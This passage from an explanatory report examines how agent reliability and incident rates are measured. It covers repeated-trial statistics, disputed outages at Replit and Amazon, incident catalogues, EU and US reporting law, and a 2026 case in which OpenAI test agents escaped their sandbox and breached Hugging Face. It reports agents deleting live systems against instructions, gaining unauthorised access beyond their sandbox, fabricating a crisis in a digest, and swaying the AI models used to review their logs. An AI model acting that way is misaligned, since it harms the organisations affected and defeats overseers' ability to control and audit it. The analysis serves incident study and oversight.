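| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
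| 20,000 | 0.15 in 1,000 |

The last row matches the invented company's first-year rate. Even in a pilot that large, the runs would need to be independent and resemble later use. If a company tests 30 tasks ten times each, it learns a lot about those 30 tasks from the 300 runs, but much less about the thousands of others customers may bring.

### Why one success rate can mislead

Repeating a task does reveal whether an agent succeeds every time, which a single attempt can't. Consider two invented agents that each succeed in 60% of attempts at 100 tasks:

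| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Always succeeds on 60 tasks and never on the other 40 | Succeeds 60% of the time on every task |
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 60% | 99% |
| Five successes in five attempts | 60% | 8% |

The last row shows pass^k for k = 5. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines pass^k as the probability that k attempts at a task all succeed, averaged across tasks. A company could use Agent A safely by keeping it away from the 40 tasks it fails, but there is no equivalent set of tasks to avoid for Agent B. Testing each agent once per task could not distinguish the two.

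Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from another, τ-bench. Their measure of outcome consistency takes the success rate p on each task and averages (2p − 1)² across tasks. It equals 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task and 0 if every task is a coin toss. Agent A would score 1 and Agent B 0.04. (With only five attempts per task, luck makes an agent look steadier than it is, so Agent B would score about 0.23 on average.)

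Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. The researchers had switched off deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be even less consistent. Overall reliability, which combines consistency with robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of an agent's confidence, improved much more slowly than average success. It improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA.

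Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also lowered some models' success, particularly on GAIA. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. A company that has people review only an agent's low-confidence answers could therefore still miss many of the agent's errors.

Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and one software set-up for each, so other agents may behave differently. Success rates also give all failures equal weight, although overcharging a customer does more harm than giving up on a booking.

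For this reason, the researchers scored safety separately, using a language model to judge whether agents had broken rules and how serious each violation was. The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. Each model had 130 runs of the customer-service test under standard conditions. Even if none contained a serious violation, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 2.3%. The real limit would be higher because the runs repeat the same 26 tasks.

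## Case reports and public incident catalogues

Most trials and tests are too small or too short for serious production incidents to occur. Case reports start with an incident and trace how it happened. They can show in detail how an agent does harm, but the people closest to a case often disagree about its cause, which can determine whether anyone counts the case.

### Replit's deleted database

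In July 2025, a Replit agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to Kumar and colleagues, the agent had also received repeated instructions not to make changes. They classify it as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a coding task that a user had given it.

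The case shows why an instruction is a weak safeguard. Removing the agent's write access until the freeze ended would have prevented it from deleting the database, however it interpreted its instructions.

### Amazon's 13-hour outage

In mid-December 2025, the tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, use to track their spending stopped working for about 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused the outage of the tool, Cost Explorer. The newspaper's account relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

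Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions) that allowed more than expected. The employees' account appears in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* and in Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, which also includes Amazon's remark about coincidence.

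| | Employees, through the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's part | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | AI's involvement was a "coincidence" |
| The engineers' part | They let the AI resolve the issue without intervening | One engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Could it have happened without AI? | The outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" once engineers left the AI alone | Yes, with any developer tool or by hand |
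| Other outages | An earlier one involved Amazon's coding assistant Q Developer | None at AWS; the other event happened elsewhere in Amazon |

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amazon did not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro had deleted the environment, and the employees themselves said that people had given Kiro the freedom to act. The outage seems to have required both broad permissions and an agent that chose a drastic repair, and each side emphasises one of these conditions.

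A single outage can't show whether using an agent raised the risk. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but comparing incident rates requires knowing how often engineers and agents would do so. If experienced engineers almost never delete a live environment to fix a problem, and agents do it occasionally, then using the agent raised the risk even though the permissions were the same.

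How large the outage seems also depends on the comparison. Amazon's post described the affected area as one of its 39 regions worldwide, while AWS told The Decoder it was one of two regions in mainland China, which is probably closer to how a customer there would see it. Amazon also said it had received no customer enquiries about the interruption. After the outage, it introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which would help whichever account is right.

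### Bad advice on the retail website

A second dispute followed within three weeks. Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a review meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC and the Financial Times viewed internal documents.

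Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

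The deleted reference is weak evidence about the other three incidents, since the author may have removed it because it was wrong or embarrassing. According to Roytburg, the executive who ran the meeting wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. That suggests the concern went beyond one outdated wiki page, but it doesn't show how many incidents AI contributed to.

### How the attribution rule changes the count

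The broad and narrow rules described earlier give different results for these cases. A third rule, closer to Amazon's reasoning, would count an incident only if the fault lay in the AI tool and not in a person's decision or permissions.

| Attribution rule | Replit | Kiro | Amazon's retail website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: an agent's code or action played a part | Counted | Counted | One incident counted, if advice is an action |
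| Narrow: an agent set it off without a person's approval | Counted | Counted on the employees' account; unclear on Amazon's | Not counted |
| Fault in the AI tool alone | Debatable, because the agent had write access | Not counted | Not counted |

Amazon's two disputes could therefore count as two incidents, one, or none. The third rule would exclude most serious incidents, because an agent can rarely do much damage unless somebody has given it access. A company that applied this rule could report almost no agent incidents even if its agents were involved in many.

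Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, criticises Amazon for blaming its engineers in both disputes. This is a commentator's opinion, but he and Amazon give the same causes for the retail incident: an agent read old documentation, an engineer trusted its advice, and there were too few safeguards to limit the damage. They disagree about whether to call it an AI incident.

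The public learned of AI's possible role in both cases because employees talked to reporters or reporters obtained internal documents. Another company could have had identical outages without producing a case for anyone to study.

### Failures that nobody noticed

All of these incidents were obvious once they happened. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) instead studies failures that occur while every automatic check passes. Wu built and runs a personal assistant that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising articles and sending a daily digest. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, he documented 22 such failures, each with a full postmortem (a written analysis done after the incident).

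| Type of silent failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating environment | 1 | A messaging app folded long messages at an undocumented length |
| Wrong assumption about the system | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Lost or diluted error message | 5 | An alert gave only a generic error code because successive steps had dropped the cause |
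| Fabrication | 4 | The assistant reported an industry crisis that had not happened |
| Missed operational step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The invented crisis began with an ordinary software fault and ended in a convincing falsehood. A malformed character broke a request to the language model, and another step saved the resulting error messages where the system normally kept its findings from articles. The model then received these errors with a request to find common themes, and it wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The assistant sent this analysis to Wu as a routine digest.

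The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest case, backups to an external disk were failing because the operating system denied access. The tools Wu used to investigate were also denied access and returned empty results that looked normal.

A person reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. The system's 4,286 automated tests could hardly have caught many of the 22, because Wu included only failures that the automatic checks had missed. His review of the first 15 incidents is more informative. He found that the existing governance checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but that checks added afterwards would have blocked 13 from recurring.

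A company that relies on automatic alerts to count incidents could miss many of them. If 70% of silent failures are found only because someone reads the output, an agent that passes its work straight to another program could have many incidents with very few of them logged.

Wu's percentages may not apply elsewhere. The study covers one assistant on one computer, with one unusually attentive user. Wu classified the failures with Claude, which also helped to build the system, write the postmortems and draft the paper. Nobody independent checked the classification. The 22 cases are not a full count of the system's incidents, because they leave out crashes that were immediately obvious and silent failures that nobody has noticed yet. Some of the cases, such as a misleading digest for one reader, would be trivial in a company's log.

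### An agent that investigates incidents

Pinto studied eight database incidents as a participant observer. He worked at the company and directed the agent as it searched for the causes. The study shows what an agent does after an incident has begun, which the cases above leave out.

Five of the incidents arose only when many processes used the database at once. In all five, the agent first settled on a wrong explanation or an inadequate fix. In one investigation into slow message delivery, it rejected six explanations before finding the cause, a limit on how many retries the system handled in each cycle. Raising the limit from five to eight solved the problem. The other three incidents needed no special access to production. The first fix held in two of them and relieved only the symptom in the third.

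Pinto attributes most of the difficulty to the agent's lack of access. The agent could not watch the database while processes were blocking one another, and the evidence was often gone by the time it received any data. But in four of the five cases, the agent also made a reasoning error, such as overlooking a setting in files it could read. Each wrong fix that reached production required another release and more waiting.

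One of the agent's fixes also introduced a fault. The agent added a step that retried the work after a deadlock, in which two processes each wait for the other. The retry discarded changes that the system had not yet saved, so the agent had to correct that step.

These events are hard to attribute. A survey of incidents "involving" an AI agent might count all eight, although the agent clearly introduced a new fault in only one. The agent's wrong guesses may also have prolonged incidents it did not cause. A count of agent-caused incidents would miss that harm, though measuring recovery time might capture it.

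The study can't show whether the agent made recovery slower or faster overall, because it didn't compare the agent with engineers working alone. People might have made the same wrong guesses with the same evidence. Pinto classified the agent's errors alone, and all the incidents happened within ten days at one site with unusually heavy database use. About 79% of the agent's model calls went to a DeepSeek model that the company encouraged because it was cheaper, so a stronger model might have done better.

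### How the Agent Incident Registry selects its records

Catalogues collect many cases so that researchers can compare them. For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needed a retrievable source and a supporting quotation. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked such support.

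The registry strictly separates real harm from demonstrations. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it. They called this a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues recorded it as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer. The registry does count the deleted Replit database as real harm.

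How an event became public almost determines which group it falls into:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure in which no attacker was involved | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Security flaw reported by its finder or the vendor | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

The overall share of entries with real harm, 38%, therefore depends mainly on how many security researchers' reports the catalogue contains. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations next year, the share would fall to about 27% even if no agent had become safer.

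The share of records involving real harm also depends on which systems are included. The 487 records include 44 about physical systems that do not use generative AI, and 43 of those involved real harm. For their main analysis, Kumar and colleagues kept only the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved real harm.

Removing sources changes that figure considerably. The largest source, an independent security-research website, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with real harm. Without it, the share rises to 31% (81 of 261), and without the ten largest sources, to 40% (67 of 166). Each figure describes a different collection of published reports, so none is the correct figure for agents in general.

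Kumar and colleagues report other limits. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't show whether two people working separately would choose the same labels. They searched in English, and they disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells agent-security products.

### Why 54% against 8% is not an effect of autonomy

Among the 336 records, real harm occurred in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about systems that needed a person's approval. It would be easy to conclude that approval prevents most harm. Grouping the records by how they became public shows why that conclusion doesn't follow:

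| Level of autonomy | All records with real harm | Harm in reports from actual use | Harm in reported flaws and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval required | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, reports from actual use nearly always involve real harm, and other reports almost never do. The levels differ mainly in the share of reports that come from actual use, which is 56% for fully autonomous systems but only 8% for systems that require approval. If that share were also 8% for fully autonomous systems, about 14% of their reports would involve real harm, not 54%.

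The remaining gap between 14% and 8% is no better as evidence, since the approval group contains only two reports from actual use. More importantly, incidents that reviewers prevent rarely leave a public record. If a reviewer stops an agent from deleting a database, a newspaper or security researcher usually has nothing to report. The table could look the same whether approval prevents thousands of incidents or very few. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know how often comparable agents ran with and without approval.

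### Other catalogues

The AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development cover all kinds of AI. The database groups public reports about the same event into one entry. The monitor gathers news automatically and includes hazards, which could have led to harm, as well as incidents. Their totals therefore can't serve as counts of agent incidents.

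The AI Incident Database and the OECD's catalogue both list the Kiro outage. The description in *Incident 1442* (2026) includes Amazon's denial, and Amazon's rebuttal is one of the five linked reports, but an automatic classifier lists AI as the main cause. The OECD's entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), includes an AI-generated explanation that a Kiro malfunction directly caused the harm. Its summary also describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although the Amazon employees had said that engineers allowed them. Anyone who counts such entries without reading them accepts the classifier's answer on whether AI caused the outage, a question on which Amazon and its employees disagree.

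*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) has a smaller collection of 62 agent failures, assembled to test its ideas about how companies should govern agents. Of these, 35 came from the AI Incident Database, 26 from company postmortems and researchers' disclosures, and one from another repository. Because catalogues borrow from each other in this way, adding their totals would count some incidents twice.

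The size of the collection also depends on how an agent is defined. Telukunta and colleagues had a language model screen 363 candidates, then gave the same instructions to a model from a second company. The two screenings differed mostly on whether a system had acted autonomously enough to qualify. An author settled the differences, which added 13 cases that the first screening had excluded. The team later removed one, about a physical vehicle, so the collection grew from 50 cases to 62.

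### What a case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. The Replit deletion showed that an agent can violate a code freeze even when told to respect it. The retail outage showed that an agent can contribute to a serious incident without changing any code. Cases also show that incidents can be at least as severe as the worst one made public. An engineering manager can use these facts without knowing the incident rate, for example by checking whether any agent at the company can delete a live database and its backups.

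Catalogues can also reveal gaps in testing. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. In every test, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. But 92 of the registry's records describe failures with no attacker, and nearly all of those did real harm. A company that ran only InjecAgent would not test for accidental deletions like Replit's.

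### Why the number of cases is not a trend

The number of records in a catalogue depends on three things:

Records = exposure × incident rate × share of incidents that become public and reach the catalogue

A catalogue shows only how many incidents were recorded in it. Suppose companies run one million agent sessions in a year, with 0.15 incidents per 1,000 sessions. If 10% of the resulting 150 incidents reach a catalogue, it gains 15 records. The next year, companies run four million sessions at the same incident rate and have 600 incidents, but journalists have lost interest and only 2.5% reach the catalogue. It gains 15 records again, although the number of incidents has quadrupled and the rate has not changed. Companies' reasons for keeping incidents private could change the published share just as much.

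Real counts are equally hard to interpret. Of the 62 cases that Telukunta and colleagues collected, 5 happened in 2023, 9 in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 11 from January to July 2026. The monthly average fell from 3.1 cases in 2025 to 1.6 in 2026, so the researchers' description of the record as accelerating fits only the years up to 2025.

Part of that fall probably reflects the usual delay in reporting. The AI Incident Database, for example, created its entry on the Kiro outage nearly four months after the event. Telukunta and colleagues also warn that public data over-represent spectacular failures relative to silent ones. If companies learn to stop agents from deleting databases while unnoticed invoice errors multiply, a catalogue could list fewer cases in a year when agents did more harm.

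## Why organisations rarely publish incident data

Incident catalogues can list only the incidents that somebody makes public. Some organisations can't count their agents' incidents. Others could, but have reasons to keep the result private, such as advice from their lawyers. The law seldom requires either group to publish. Better logs would help the first group count incidents but wouldn't lead the second group to publish them.

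### Organisations that cannot count

To count agent incidents, an organisation has to know which agents it runs, notice when one goes wrong and tell its actions apart from people's. In ServiceNow's Indian survey, 37% of organisations had found unregistered agents in production. According to ETV Bharat, only 18% could see all their agents in one place, and 51% had automatic, real-time detection of unusual agent behaviour.

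The 37% includes only organisations that found such agents, so others may have them without knowing. Indian firms may also differ from firms elsewhere.

Unregistered agents can make a company's calculated incident rate too low or too high. Suppose the invented company's registered agents cause 15 incidents in 100,000 sessions, or 0.15 per 1,000. Unregistered agents, which nobody has tested, cause another 12 in 20,000 sessions. The true rate is 27 in 120,000, or 0.225 per 1,000. If the company overlooks the unregistered agents, it will calculate 0.15. If it counts their incidents but has no record of their sessions, it will calculate 0.27.

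Even a registered agent may leave records that look like a person's. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. Six of them present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, and only seven have stable, published identifiers that a website can check. A supplier that receives a wrong order through its website may be unable to tell whether the customer's employee or AI agent placed it.

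Organisations that buy agents may also lack records of how much they use them. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Public documents for many of the agents sold to businesses did not make clear whether anyone could monitor individual runs. Some of these products may keep better records than their documentation suggests.

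Responsibility for an agent is also often split between companies. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers build agents on its platform with models from OpenAI. The customer chooses what the agent may do and whether it needs approval, but can't inspect how the model works. HubSpot can't anticipate every use. If such an agent e-mails the wrong price list to a thousand clients, each company may hold only part of the evidence about the cause.

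Some failures go unnoticed even at companies that build the models. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three other organisations. One of these incidents went undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Most companies that use agents have less expertise in monitoring them than Anthropic.

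A company that wants to count incidents also has no agreed method. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, reports that researchers often disagree on how to describe the failures of single agents and how to estimate their frequency.

These obstacles can't fully explain why organisations rarely publish incident data. In ServiceNow's survey of 500 organisations, 47% said they could produce a complete package of evidence on demand. If that is true, about 235 organisations already have much of what they would need to start counting incidents. Some may be overconfident, but it would be surprising if none could estimate an incident rate.

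### Reasons to keep a count private

Companies seldom explain why they have not published something, so outsiders have to infer most of their motives from their incentives. The best-documented motive is fear of liability. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and other developers have signed, states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing".

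Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the assurance exists because developers would otherwise have an incentive to classify ambiguous events as too minor to report. Hennis writes for a company that sells AI compliance training, but his reading is plausible. The Commission repeats the assurance with its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The repetition shows that officials expected companies to worry about liability, but not how many incidents companies have withheld for that reason.

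Legal privilege gives companies another reason not to publish incident data. An investigation carried out to get legal advice can be protected from disclosure in court, but the company can lose that protection by sharing the findings. The protection is also uncertain. In 2020, a US federal court ordered Capital One to give the forensic report on its 2019 data breach to customers who were suing the bank. A company that expects a lawsuit over an agent's mistake may therefore keep its postmortem within a small group, or avoid writing one.

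Contracts and security concerns could also discourage publication, although the evidence for both is again indirect. A payroll company may have promised to keep information about its clients' systems confidential. If its agent sends one client's staff the wrong payslips, even an anonymous report might identify that client to others in the industry. Explaining how the agent got access to the payslips could also help someone else get them.

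The AI Agent Index provides some evidence about reputation, because it shows which results developers choose to publish. Nine of the 30 agents had published results on capability tests, while 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. For each agent, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of information on safety, evaluation and social impact. They found nothing in 135 of the 240 cases, or 56%. The gaps were largest for agents sold to businesses:

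| Type of agent | Safety information sought | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 96 items | 42 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 40 items | 24 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 104 items | 69 (66%) |

The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. A company with missing information may never have run the test, so the gap doesn't prove that it is hiding a bad result. The Index covers developers' safety documents, not deployers' incident logs. But if developers rarely publish results from tests they control, it is less surprising that their customers don't publish their own failures.

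A company that publishes first may also look worse than rivals that say nothing. Amazon's dispute over the cause of its outages shows how much a company can care about the way an incident is labelled once it becomes public. Most companies have had no incident reported, so staying silent does them little immediate harm.

### What the law requires

Few laws specifically require reports of AI incidents. By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed such laws for developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. Older rules on financial services and securities cover some technology failures, whether or not AI was involved.

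| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Whether the public sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident linked to the system | National market surveillance authorities | No general duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish |
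| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days | Only in anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident involving a frontier model | The state, within 72 hours | No general duty to publish individual reports |
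| The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major technology-related incident, whatever the cause | The firm's financial supervisor | Only in yearly aggregate reports, though affected clients may be told |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule of 2023 | Companies listed in the US | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors | The SEC, within four business days of that judgement | Yes |

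The AI Act sets a high threshold for a "serious incident". As DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out, the incident must lead directly or indirectly to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

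Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes the provider's duty to notify national authorities promptly. The Commission had expected the article to apply from August 2026, but a law passed in July 2026 postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. They will apply from December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then.

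Attribution also affects when a provider must report. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, the deadlines start once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link to its system, or considers one reasonably likely. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects every applicant over 50 after a customer changes the agent's settings. The provider might blame the customer and conclude that it doesn't have to report, although the Act's definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes.

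Incidents involving several agents fit the rules even less well. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one failure. They cite German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit agreement. Each algorithm might have worked as its provider intended, so no provider would have had an obvious malfunction to report.

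### Ordinary outages at deployers

If a coding agent breaks the invented shop's checkout for forty minutes, none of the rules in the table would normally require a report. The shop does not develop frontier models, a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, and the outage causes no lasting harm. Even if the shop were listed in the US, investors would probably not consider forty minutes of lost sales important.

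A much larger failure could also fall outside the AI rules. The 13-hour AWS outage prevented some customers from tracking their spending, which is far from the harms in the AI Act's definition. Deleting a live database might count as serious harm to property if the loss were permanent, but an ordinary coding agent would not usually be a high-risk system.

Banks are a partial exception because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires them to report major outages, whatever the cause, so their supervisors would learn of the worst ones caused by agents. But the reporting form uses broad categories of cause, such as system failure and human error, and has none for AI agents. Nobody could calculate an agent incident rate from these reports without reinvestigating each incident.

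The SEC rule also covers deployers, and the reports it requires are public. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that an accidental event could count as a cybersecurity incident. A company whose agent accidentally exposed millions of customer records might therefore have to file a public report, but an exposure of 50 records would probably not be material enough to require one. EU data-protection law has a lower threshold. If the shop's customer-service agent reveals a customer's address, the shop may have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours, but the authority does not have to publish the notice.

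The rules that cover ordinary deployers don't require them to report whether an agent was involved in an incident, and the rules about AI mostly cover developers or high-risk systems. None of these rules requires organisations to report how much they use agents, so nobody could calculate an incident rate from the reports even if every organisation complied.

### The Hugging Face breach

Companies nevertheless published much more about agent incidents in the summer of 2026 than they had before. The most detailed disclosures concern OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its commercial products use, because it expected the agents to stay in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

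| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | The agents had reached the open internet, and an internal OpenAI team noticed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised another alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
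| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, published reports |

The May date comes from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, and the June alert comes from Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026) gives the dates of the attack and of OpenAI's response.

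OpenAI disclosed the incident two days after detecting the suspicious activity, but eight weeks after its staff first saw agents escaping from the sandbox. The escape in May looked like a near miss because the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI said it was sharing its preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. That reason may well have been sincere, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. Hugging Face or the police might have identified OpenAI's agents even if OpenAI had said nothing.

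Nobody faces such pressure to disclose an outage inside a single company. When the invented shop's checkout fails, customers see an error message, but only the shop's staff can find out that an agent wrote the faulty code. The disclosures of 2026 are therefore weak evidence that companies will start to report ordinary production incidents voluntarily.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, examine the breach on its premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

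OpenAI still set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the single week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Redwood Research's edition of the report (2026) lists a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the outside researchers did not examine the first escape in May, and only OpenAI's report covers the full two months.

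The researchers also had trouble analysing the agents' records. They used AI models similar to those involved in the breach to read them, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the agents' own reasoning often swayed these models. A company that uses an AI model to classify its incident log could undercount incidents for the same reason, if the model accepts an agent's explanation that nothing went wrong.

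METR has since asked for investigators to get deeper access in future cases, including the ability to rerun the models involved, interview staff and search training data to see how often similar incidents occurred, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That search could begin to show how common such incidents are, which a detailed account of one breach can't do.

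### Disclosures by other companies

Anthropic disclosed its three incidents nine days after OpenAI disclosed its own. On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a security test, and AISI published its report on unsanctioned actions the same day. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted others to re-examine their tests. It may also have made disclosure less damaging, since the companies that followed were not alone in reporting incidents. The timing alone doesn't show whether either explanation is right.

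An EU official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies were therefore willing to share at least some information privately first, although they must have known that the incidents would probably come out.

A second OpenAI incident shows that disclosure can be slower when no victim has raised the alarm. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders knew about the takeover for weeks before saying anything publicly. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report, but did not say when the report arrived or which provision it fell under.

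Hennis doubts that the law required that report, since nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed. He suggests that OpenAI reported anyway because it had just promised to disclose more, and arguing that the event was too minor would have looked bad. If he is right, reputation can also be a reason to report, at least for a company already under scrutiny.

### The dispute over the EU's powers

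The two companies' incidents have become the first test of how far the AI Act's reporting duties extend. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating both. Citing Euronews, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has confirmed that the AI Office sent such requests, but she did not name the companies.

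Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts some research, and the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach was for internal use only. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If it is unclear whether the Act covers an attack on 41 production servers, companies have little reason to expect it to cover a smaller incident such as a wrong refund.

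In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic new questions, including how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The answers could provide an official count for two developers. To turn that count into a rate, the Commission would also need to know how many comparable tests the companies ran, and the count would still provide little information about their customers' production systems.

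The US has no general federal requirement to report such incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face breach was unprecedented but could not know, because reporting was "still voluntary". He wants Congress to make reporting mandatory. California's law already covers some incidents, but it covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either in the Hugging Face breach.

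### The case against publication

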